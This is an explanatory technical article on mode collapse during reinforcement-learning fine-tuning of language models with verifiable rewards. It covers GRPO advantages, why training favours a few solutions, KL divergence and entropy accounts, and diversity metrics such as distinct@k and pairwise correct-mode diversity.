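# Mode collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, and how to measure it with success rate and solution quality

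## What is mode collapse in a language model trained by reinforcement learning?

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a language model's output during training. A model that used to give several different answers to the same question starts giving versions of a single answer nearly every time. The loss is easiest to see on problems with more than one correct answer. It often occurs during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

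Mode collapse can occur in graph colouring, where the task is to give each point of a network one of three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on such problems from ModeBench, their benchmark of tasks with several correct solutions. One of the problems has six valid colourings. As training went on, the model's accuracy rose, but its correct answers concentrated on one colouring and the other five became rare. Measuring only accuracy would have shown the improvement and missed the loss of variety.

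### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. The product of the probabilities along the way is the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

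Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy. Sending the same prompt a hundred times draws a hundred answers from the policy, and some of them will be alike.

Temperature is a setting that controls how varied the sampled tokens are, without changing the model's parameters. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Below 1, it favours likely tokens even more, and above 1, it makes the probabilities more even. A higher temperature can recover rare solutions, as d'Aliberti and colleagues found, but it sometimes lowers accuracy because it also makes unlikely mistakes more likely.

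### Rewards from a checker

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores as rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of open models, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the learned reward model with a program, called the verifier. It named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or tested whether a text obeyed explicit instructions. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, though most later work uses 1 and 0. The objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage.

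The reward is 1 if a colouring is valid and 0 otherwise, so all six valid colourings of the graph earn the same reward.

Researchers had noticed narrowing before they trained models on verified answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF makes a model's output less diverse than supervised fine-tuning does, the simpler stage in which a model imitates example answers. Later studies, which *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews, reported similar losses in vocabulary, syntax, meaning and concepts. Those findings concern variety in text generally. Narrowing among answers that a program has certified as correct is more specific, and the removal of bad answers cannot explain it.

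### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning rewards into parameter updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, initially with a learned reward model. For each prompt, the training program samples several answers from the policy, which together form the rollout group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but groups of 8 or 16 are now more common.

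Training of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from answers just produced by its current policy or a very recent copy of it. After each update, the program samples new answers. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the model as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the fresh answers later gave clearly better results. The drawback of on-policy training is that a correct answer outside the current sample does not directly affect the update, however good it is.

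GRPO turns the reward $r_i$ of each answer into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update should favour or disfavour that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Every token of the answer receives the same advantage. A positive value pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative value pushes it down.

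In a group of eight answers, two of them correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages of the correct answers total about +3.46 and those of the wrong answers about −3.46, so they cancel. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that the two totals cancel in every group with both correct and wrong answers.

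More generally, when $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, each correct answer gets $+\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, a formula that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) also gives, and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For a group of eight:

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
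| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a success on a problem the model usually fails, and weakly reinforces a success on an easy problem. But the calculation doesn't use the content of the correct answers, so the two successes in the group each get +1.73 whether they are the same colouring or different ones.

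Even a reward that accounts for the distance between answers can fail to favor different answers over copies. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyzes such a reward for a group of two answers. The distance only multiplies the difference in quality when the advantage is computed, so two good answers of equal quality get zero advantage whether they are different or copies of each other.

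The graph-colouring run used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by $\sigma$. With this variant, the same group of eight yields +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. These values are smaller, but they still don't depend on which colouring the model found.

When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Bay and Yearick (2026) call such groups silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% on a problem the model solves half the time and about 66% on one it solves one time in twenty. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they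 estimate that 44% of groups are silent overall.

Silent groups affect diversity as well as efficiency. A group of eight correct answers is silent whether it repeats one valid colouring eight times or covers all six. The reward therefore neither corrects a policy that has narrowed to one reliable solution nor favours a policy that has kept all six.

### Solution modes and their loss

A solution mode is a set of correct answers that a stated rule counts as one solution. In graph colouring, two answers belong to the same mode if they give the same list of colours, even if their spacing differs. In another ModeBench task, the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that makes 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. The expressions 6 × 9 ÷ 3 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 belong to one mode because they differ only in the order of multiplication, while 3 + 6 + 9 belongs to another.

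Written-out mathematical reasoning is harder to sort into modes. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) place two solutions in the same mode when both use the same core strategy. This grouping is a matter of judgement, and they had people audit it.

Their paper also gives a usable definition of collapse. It starts from the answers that have both a correct result and valid reasoning, and asks what share of them falls in each mode $z$. Call that share $q(z)$. The effective number of modes is

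$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_z q(z)\log q(z)\Big)$$

The effective number of modes equals six when six modes have equal shares, and it approaches one as a single mode's share approaches 100%. Yu and colleagues define mode collapse as training that concentrates the shares on a substantially smaller effective set of modes and suppresses modes that had a non-negligible probability at the start. They call any finite decrease in the effective number "contraction", and they use "partial collapse" only if the researcher has fixed a threshold in advance. Complete collapse is the limit in which one mode remains.

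d'Aliberti and colleagues, however, use the term more broadly, for any decline during RLVR in the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes. The stricter usage seems preferable, because almost any training will shift the modes' shares a little, and a term that covers both a slight shift and a near-total loss is not very useful.

Some invented numbers for the graph with six colourings show how learning, contraction and collapse differ:

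| | Share of answers that are correct | Probability of the six valid colourings | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% each | 6.0 |
| Learning | 90% | 15% each | 6.0 |
| Contraction | 90% | 28% each for three, 2% each for the others | 3.8 |
| Collapse | 90% | 85% for one, 1% each for the others | 1.4 |

Learning moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones. The policy becomes more concentrated because it produces fewer wrong answers, but its correct answers are as varied as before. In contraction, some colourings become rare, but the policy still produces several others regularly. In collapse, nearly every correct answer is the same colouring. Accuracy triples in all of these cases.

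Two other changes can look like mode collapse in written-out reasoning. A model may settle on a standard wording while still using all its old strategies. It may also stop reaching right answers through invalid steps, which removes only responses that were never valid solutions. Yu and colleagues distinguish both changes from a loss of modes.

In their own experiments on mathematics, they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six RLVR algorithms, and the effective number of modes fell in every trained model for which they could report it. But the models kept between 84% and 99.9% of the original number, so the contraction was mostly mild, which shows why the degree needs to be stated. The experiments used one training run per setting and one family of models, so they are weak evidence of how far other models would narrow.

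Collapse makes the lost solutions rare, but generally not impossible. A language model computes token probabilities with the softmax, a function that generally gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can still produce each old colouring. In practice, a rare colouring can be hard to distinguish from an impossible one. A colouring with a probability of 5% appears in about 34% of groups of eight answers. At 1% it appears in about 8% of groups, and at 0.01% in fewer than one group in a thousand. An experimenter who draws a few dozen answers without seeing a colouring has shown only that it is rare under the current policy, not that the model can no longer produce it.

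Mode collapse does harm even if it only makes other answers rare. Sampling many answers and keeping the best one gains little when the samples are copies of each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that, on optimisation problems, a policy that settles early on one good solution stops finding better ones. Collapse also hinders further training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the loss of diversity on questions a model has already solved spreads to questions it has not solved, where alternatives would be most useful.

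## Why does training on verified answers favour a few solutions?

All valid colourings of a graph earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state as a theorem that any policy that gives only correct answers reaches the highest possible expected reward, however it divides its probability among them. The reward alone therefore can't explain why training narrows the answers. Some researchers attribute the narrowing to a feedback loop in the updates, others to the divergence that the training objective minimises, and others to a loss of entropy.

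### How a small lead grows

On-policy training learns from the answers it samples, and it samples likely answers more often. A simple model shows what follows. Treat each possible outcome $i$ for a prompt as one option with its own adjustable score $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. For this model, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

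$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. The bracketed term is the advantage before dividing by the standard deviation, and it is the same for all correct outcomes. The factor $p_i$ comes from sampling, since an outcome with probability 0.30 makes up 30% of the samples on average, and each of those samples pushes its logit by the same amount.

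Suppose that a prompt has two correct solutions, a common one with probability 0.30 and a rare one with 0.10, and that wrong answers, treated as one outcome, have the remaining 0.60. The average reward is 0.40. One exact gradient step of size 1 gives:

| | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Reward minus average | +0.60 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
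| Change in logit | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Probability after | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 |

Each probability in the last row is the old probability multiplied by $e$ raised to the change in its logit, then divided by the sum of the three results, 0.937. Success rises from 40% to about 50%. The ratio between the two correct solutions rises from 3.0 to $3 \times e^{0.12}$, about 3.4. Both solutions have become more likely, but the more common one's logit rose three times as much because it came up three times as often.

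If training continues in the same way in very small steps, the model gives these values:

| Success | Probability of the rare solution | Common solution relative to rare |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 70% | 12.5% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 8.0 |
| 99% | 4.0% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1.3% | 74 |

The rare solution gains probability at first, while there are many wrong answers to replace. Later it loses probability, even though the verifier gives it the maximum reward every time. Its logit never falls, but the common solution's logit rises faster, and the probabilities must sum to one.

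d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in this model, the average updates of Dr. GRPO and MaxRL point in the same direction and differ only in size. MaxRL is an RLVR algorithm that gives more weight to problems the language model seldom solves. The two algorithms therefore pass through the same rows of the table at different speeds. If one correct mode starts out strictly more likely than every other, its share of the correct answers tends to 100%.

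Two solutions with equal probabilities would stay equal under the average update, but real updates use finite samples. Eight answers, for example, can't divide evenly among three solutions, so some are reinforced more than others. Lochab and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour, so that early luck affects every later draw. The policy gradient amplifies early luck more than the classic urn does, because it raises the expected share of whichever solution leads, while each colour's expected share in the urn stays constant.

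The argument was tested on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, where every probability could be read off directly. GRPO was run for 300 steps with five random seeds for each starting point. When the three correct outputs began in the ratio 4:2:1, the first came to dominate in every run. The same happened from a milder ratio of 1.5:1.2:1. From an even start, every run still collapsed, with the first output dominating three runs and the other two dominating one each. The entropy of the correct outputs ended at 16% of its maximum from the 4:2:1 start and 32% from the 1.5:1.2:1 start, or about 1.2 and 1.4 effective modes out of three.

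Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test on a grid with two end points of equal reward. Thirty-five paths led to one end point and only seven to the other. GRPO found both early in training, but eventually nearly all its samples went to the one with more paths. A failure to discover the other end point therefore can't explain the result. When they divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group, which removes the extra push for common outcomes, the two end points kept comparable frequencies. This is stronger evidence for the feedback account than the collapse itself, because it comes from changing the supposed cause. The experiment also suggests that a solution a language model can write in many ways may start ahead, because its probability is the sum over all those wordings.

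### Why a rare solution stops coming back

Real training estimates the gradient from a group of rollouts, and a rare solution may be missing from that group. The advantages within a group sum to zero, so in the simple model a missing solution's logit doesn't change. For example, a group of eight drawn from the starting policy above might contain three copies of the common solution, five wrong answers and no rare solution. One Dr. GRPO step of size 1, averaged over the group, then raises the common solution's logit by 0.23 and lowers that of the wrong answers by the same amount. This increases the ratio of the common solution's probability to the rare one's from 3.0 to 3.8.

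In such an update, an unsampled solution always loses probability relative to the correct solutions in the group, but its own probability can rise. In this example, the rare solution rises from 10% to 10.5% because the wrong answers lose more probability than the common solution gains. Once few wrong answers remain, the rare solution's probability falls. The claim by Lochab and colleagues that an unsampled solution loses probability is therefore too general.

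As the mode's probability falls from 10% to 1.3%, the share of groups of eight that contain it falls from 57% to 10%. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that if no advantage is larger than $B$ in size, the average size of the update to a mode with probability $\pi_b$ is at most $2B\pi_b(1-\pi_b)$. For a rare mode, halving the probability roughly halves this limit.

Larger groups of answers should catch more rare solutions, but increasing the group size from 16 to 24 helped very little in experiments across the five task domains of ModeBench. After training with the smaller groups, two correct answers to the same problem belonged to different modes only 0.4% of the time. With the larger groups the figure was 0.8%, and extending the training from eight passes over the data to twelve raised it to 1.3%. The larger groups also did little to restore the training signal. The share of updates with both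 correct and wrong answers in the group rose only from 16.1% to 18.5%.

As success nears 100%, the feedback weakens too. Let $P$ be the probability of success and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the two solutions' shares of the correct answers. The gradient formula then gives the rate at which the log of their ratio grows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_1}{q_2} = P(1-P)(q_1 - q_2)$$

For given shares, the growth is fastest on a problem that the model solves half the time, and it stops at 0% and 100%. In the example, the model needs about 60 steps of size 1 to reach 99% success and about 460 more to reach 99.9%. With real groups of eight answers, 92% of groups give no learning signal by the time success reaches 99%, because all eight answers are correct. The collapse therefore slows down, but nothing in the formula moves the solutions back towards equal shares.

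With binary rewards, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as success rises, and late in the example the ratio between outcomes grows only with about the square root of the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues describe this ratio as growing exponentially, and Lochab and colleagues describe the divergence as accelerating, but both descriptions treat the advantage as roughly constant. Although complete collapse is the theoretical limit, a training run of ordinary length may end well short of it.

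The model also simplifies by giving each outcome its own logit, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every answer to every prompt. d'Aliberti and colleagues list other things their analysis omits, including the penalty for leaving the reference policy, entropy bonuses, the clipping of large updates and the behaviour of the optimiser. The toy policy also received 300 updates on a single problem, while the ModeBench runs made eight passes over their training problems and Lochab and colleagues' mathematics runs made two.

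If feedback causes collapse in real models, much of it presumably builds up across problems, for example as a habit of giving the first point of every graph the same colour. Shared parameters can also help a solution that is missing on one problem, because practice on another may preserve the strategy behind it. The mild contraction that Yu and colleagues measured in mathematics suggests that feedback need not lead to complete collapse.

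### Reverse and forward KL divergence

Li and colleagues trace the collapse to the objective itself. Their argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It depends on the order of the two distributions. For a policy $\pi$ and a target $p^*$, the reverse and forward divergences are

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p^*(y)}, \qquad D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

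Reverse KL averages over the policy's answers, so an answer the policy never gives adds nothing to the sum. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any of them. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, makes the stronger claim that a policy can collapse onto one mode under reverse KL without penalty.

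A target with two equally likely answers shows that there is a penalty, though a limited one. The last two columns below give the push on the rarer answer's logit in a gradient step of size 1 that reduces the divergence:

| Policy's split between the answers | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Push on the rarer answer, reverse | Push on the rarer answer, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
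| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 | 0.0009 | 0.50 |

Complete collapse onto one answer gives a reverse KL of $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the even split is still the better policy. But the gradient back towards the even split nearly disappears. As Lochab and colleagues also point out, the reverse KL gradient is weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so answers the policy rarely produces receive little correction. The forward KL gradient is weighted by the target's probabilities instead, so it continues to correct them.

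Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't mention a target distribution, so Li and colleagues have to find one. They start from an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha H(\pi)$. The entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability widely, and $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. This $\alpha$ belongs to the training objective and is separate from the temperature used in sampling. The target is the Boltzmann distribution:

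$$p^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Its logarithm is $r(y)/\alpha - \log Z$. Putting that into the definition of reverse KL gives

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = -H(\pi) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\alpha} + \log Z$$

and multiplying by $-\alpha$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha H(\pi) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha D_{\text{reverse}}$$

Since $\alpha \log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising reverse KL to the Boltzmann distribution.

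GRPO has no entropy bonus, so Li and colleagues let $\alpha$ go to zero. They conclude that the target then puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, and that training on the reward alone has the same mode-seeking behaviour as reverse KL.

The conclusion about the spike holds only if one answer has a higher reward than all the others. The Boltzmann probabilities of two answers differ by a factor of $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\alpha}$. With rewards of 1 and 0.8, that factor is about 7 at a temperature of 0.1 and nearly 500 million at 0.01. If both rewards are 1, the factor is 1 at every temperature. When $m$ answers tie for the highest reward, the probability of each approaches $1/m$ as the temperature falls. For the graph with six valid colourings, the probability therefore spreads evenly, one sixth to each colouring, instead of collapsing onto one.

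At a temperature of exactly zero, the entropy term is gone and every way of dividing the probability among the six colourings is optimal. If any entropy bonus remains, an even division is best. Neither case singles out one correct answer, so the selection must come from the updates.

Lochab and colleagues also derive the even division from an entropy bonus. Under the Boltzmann formula, wrong answers keep some probability at any positive temperature because $e^{0/\alpha}$ is 1, so the paper is mistaken in claiming that the best policy gives them a probability of exactly zero below some positive temperature. There are vastly more wrong texts than right ones, so even a small entropy bonus can reward a language model for spreading probability over many wrong texts. In Lochab and colleagues' 20-output experiment, the probability on wrong outputs rose as they increased the bonus.

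Minimising reverse KL can concentrate a policy on one mode when the policy cannot match its target. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, which the curve cannot match because it has only one. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak or the other, depending on where the fitting starts, whereas minimising forward KL places it between them.

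A language model can give high probability to many different answers, so the bell curve is a poor guide to it. In a discussion of forgetting, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the usual intuition assumes a policy with one mode, and argues that training with reverse KL can move one mode of a language model while leaving an older one intact. A language model may still fail to match a complicated target exactly, but explaining collapse by that failure requires evidence that it occurs in the model in question.

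### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

The KL penalty in many RLVR objectives is $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It changes the best possible policy to

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Two papers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer with some probability under the reference policy keeps some. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that even a perfect optimiser can produce a collapsed policy, because the target distribution itself may be concentrated on a few answers.

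The ratio between two answers in the target settles much of this disagreement:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a weak penalty, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 22,000. The other answer is still possible, according to the first paper, but nobody would see it in practice.

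If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference policy at every $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, since a solution that was rare before training stays rare relative to the others, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that. Their account fits a reference policy that already gives 99% of its correct answers in one mode, but it doesn't explain why a model becomes narrower than it was before training. In the example with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, the best policy under the penalty could have a success rate near 100% and would still prefer the common solution by only 3 to 1. The feedback model without a penalty reached 24 to 1 at 99% success. A policy that loses modes it had at the start has therefore moved away from the best policy under the penalty.

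An entropy bonus or a KL penalty gives the objective an optimum that keeps every tied answer, so collapse is not strictly inevitable with these terms, contrary to a claim by Sinha and colleagues. Their experiment shows why the terms may still not help much in practice. The GRPO runs on the grid included an entropy bonus, yet the end point with 35 of the 42 paths received nearly all the samples. It would have received 83% if a bonus on whole paths had reached its optimum. The bonus was too weak, or acted too locally, to stop the feedback.

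GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute the rule that reverse KL loses modes and forward KL keeps them. When they replaced the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, the resulting gradient was not the gradient of a forward KL divergence to a reward-based target, and the new target did not necessarily cover all good answers. For example, the best policy with a forward penalty works out to be $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one, so two answers with equal rewards again keep the ratio they had in the reference policy.

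This result counts more against the general rule than against Li and colleagues' proposal, which applies the forward form of the divergence to a target built from the rewards, not to the reference policy. How the policy distributes probability among several good answers depends on both the target and the direction of the divergence. The direction matters most for how strongly training corrects a policy that has strayed from its target.

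### The entropy account

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, attribute collapse to falling entropy. According to Lochab and colleagues' summary, the fall comes from a positive covariance between probability and advantage: when the likely choices are also the ones with high advantages, the updates make them likelier still. In the softmax model, the rate of change of entropy is exactly

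$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(\log p_i,\ \frac{dz_i}{dt}\right)$$

so entropy falls when the likelier outcomes receive the larger pushes.

This resembles the feedback account, but it concerns all outcomes, right and wrong. In the worked step at the start of this section, the most likely outcome was a wrong answer, and the update made it less likely. Total entropy rose from 0.90 to 0.96, but the entropy of the correct answers alone fell from 0.56 to 0.54. Total entropy therefore hid the loss of variety among the solutions. When learning removes only wrong answers, total entropy can fall without the solutions becoming less varied.

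Token entropy is an even less direct measure of how many distinct solutions a model produces. A model can spread probability over several wordings of the same colouring, and d'Aliberti and colleagues note that variety among tokens may also come from incorrect answers. In mathematics experiments, Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in a correct solution that were absent from the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 18.2% after GRPO and 15.4% when they added an entropy bonus. Raising entropy therefore did not make correct solutions more varied in these experiments, although falling entropy may well accompany collapse and speed it up by reducing exploration.

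### Equally good answers and merely adequate ones

For answers with equal rewards, the feedback account is the best explanation of the three. It predicts that the solution that starts ahead will win and that the winner will be arbitrary after an even start, and the small experiments found both. The divergence account predicts an even split among tied answers in its zero-temperature form, and with a KL penalty it predicts that they will keep their original ratios.

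A policy can also settle on an answer that is valid but not very good, such as a delivery route that visits every stop but is longer than necessary. If the verifier only checks whether the route is valid, the long route and the best one both earn a reward of 1, so the same feedback can lead the policy to settle on the long one.

If the reward does measure quality, feedback can explain why a policy stops at a worse route, whereas the zero-temperature argument predicts a spike on the best one. Suppose that an adequate route has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, the best route has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, and invalid answers earn nothing. The average reward is 0.25, which the adequate route exceeds by 0.55 and the best route by 0.75. One step of size 1 raises the adequate route's logit by $0.30 \times 0.55 = 0.165$ and the best route's by $0.01 \times 0.75 = 0.0075$.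 The adequate route goes from 30 times as likely as the best one to about 35 times, despite its lower reward.

An exact gradient would eventually correct this. Once invalid answers have almost vanished, the average reward approaches 0.8, so the adequate route no longer has an advantage, but the best route still does. However, training can reinforce the best route only when it samples it. If that route's probability has dropped to 0.1% by then, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain it, and a group with eight copies of the adequate route provides no learning signal. Training can therefore recover the best route in principle because its reward is higher, whereas when answers have tied rewards, the gradient does not favour the neglected ones.

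A strong KL penalty can keep a policy on the adequate route even with perfect optimisation. If the reference policy is 30 times as likely to take the adequate route as the best one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy is still about 4 times as likely to take it. At $\beta = 0.01$ the optimal policy takes the best route almost every time, so a policy that stays on the adequate route has not reached the optimum.

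## Why does the success rate fail to show the loss?

The success rate is the share of a model's answers that are correct, whether those answers are all alike or all different. For a single prompt, let $P$ be the probability that an answer is correct and $q_c$ the share of correct answers that belong to mode $c$. The probability of sampling mode $c$ is then $Pq_c$, and because the shares sum to one,

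$$\sum_c P q_c = P$$

The success rate therefore depends only on $P$, whereas mode collapse is a change in the shares.

Researchers often sample several answers per prompt and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Another option is distinct@k, the expected number of different correct solutions among $k$ answers:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-P)^k, \qquad \text{distinct@}k = \sum_c \left[1-(1-Pq_c)^k\right]$$

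Each term of the sum is the probability that mode $c$ appears at least once. Distinct@k depends on the shares but pass@k does not, so a model can reach a high pass@k on a problem by repeating one solution.

A fall in pass@k, averaged over many problems, can show that a model has stopped solving some of them, but not that it has lost alternative solutions to problems it still solves. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a success rate of 50%, but the first has an average pass@8 of 99.6% and the second has 50%.

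### A count that rises during collapse

Suppose a problem has four solution modes. Before training, the model is correct 10% of the time, and its correct answers are spread evenly over the four modes. After training, it is correct 95% of the time, but 90% of its correct answers belong to one mode and the other three share the rest. The middle column of the table shows a model that reached the same 95% accuracy without narrowing. PCMD, or pairwise correct-mode diversity, is the probability that two correct answers belong to different modes.

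| | Before training | Learning without narrowing | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shares of the four modes | 25% each | 25% each | 90%, then 3.3% each |
| pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 0.73 | 3.54 | 1.68 |
| PCMD | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Before training, each mode has a probability of 0.025, so distinct@8 is $4 \times (1 - 0.975^8)$, about 0.73. After the collapse, the leading mode is almost certain to appear among eight answers. Each of the other three has a probability of about 0.032 and appears among the eight with probability 0.23, which brings distinct@8 to 1.68. It has more than doubled even though the correct answers have become much more alike.

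The expected number of distinct solutions in eight answers rises from 0.73 to 1.68, and each of the three neglected modes becomes more likely, going from 2.5% to 3.2%. With the same gain in accuracy and equal shares for all modes, the expected number would have been 3.54, but comparing 0.73 with 1.68 doesn't reveal this shortfall. Subtracting pass@8 leaves the expected number of solutions beyond the first, which also hides the loss because it rises from 0.16 to 0.68. d'Aliberti and colleagues report both quantities and warn that both depend on correctness.

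### Pairwise correct-mode diversity

To remove the effect of accuracy, d'Aliberti and colleagues look only at correct answers. Two of them both belong to mode $c$ with probability $q_c^2$, so

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

PCMD is zero when every correct answer belongs to the same mode and $1 - 1/m$ when $m$ modes have equal shares. It also gives an effective number of modes:

$$N^{(2)}_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1-\text{PCMD}}$$

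The effective number of modes is the number of equally common modes that would produce the same PCMD. In the example, it falls from 4 to about 1.2. The entropy-based effective number that Yu and colleagues use also starts at 4 but falls only to about 1.5. The PCMD-based number falls further because it squares each mode's share, which gives rare modes less weight. Values from the two formulas shouldn't be compared.

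In an experiment the shares are unknown, and the estimate comes from counts. If $n_c$ of the sampled answers belong to mode $c$ and $n_+$ are correct in total, the estimator is

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n_+(n_+-1)}$$

If six correct answers are divided 4, 1 and 1 among three modes, the estimate is $1 - 12/30 = 0.6$. Subtracting the sum of the squared observed shares from 1 would give 0.5, which is too low on average because it pairs each answer with itself. The estimator is unbiased if the answers are independent samples from a fixed policy and at least two are correct.

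The effective number doesn't have this property. With exactly two correct answers, the estimate of PCMD can only be 0 or 1, and a value of 1 makes the effective number infinite. Averaging PCMD over problems before converting it is safer, though the result differs from the average of the effective numbers. For example, two problems with PCMDs of 0 and 0.75 have effective numbers of 1 and 4, which average 2.5, while their average PCMD of 0.375 converts to 1.6.

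PCMD also has a weakness, because it barely changes when a model loses rare modes. Suppose that two of the three neglected modes in the collapsed model disappear and the third takes over their share. PCMD falls only from 0.19 to 0.18, but the expected number of distinct solutions in 128 samples drops from about 3.95 to 2. Counts of distinct solutions in large samples are therefore worth reporting alongside PCMD, especially for models of similar accuracy.

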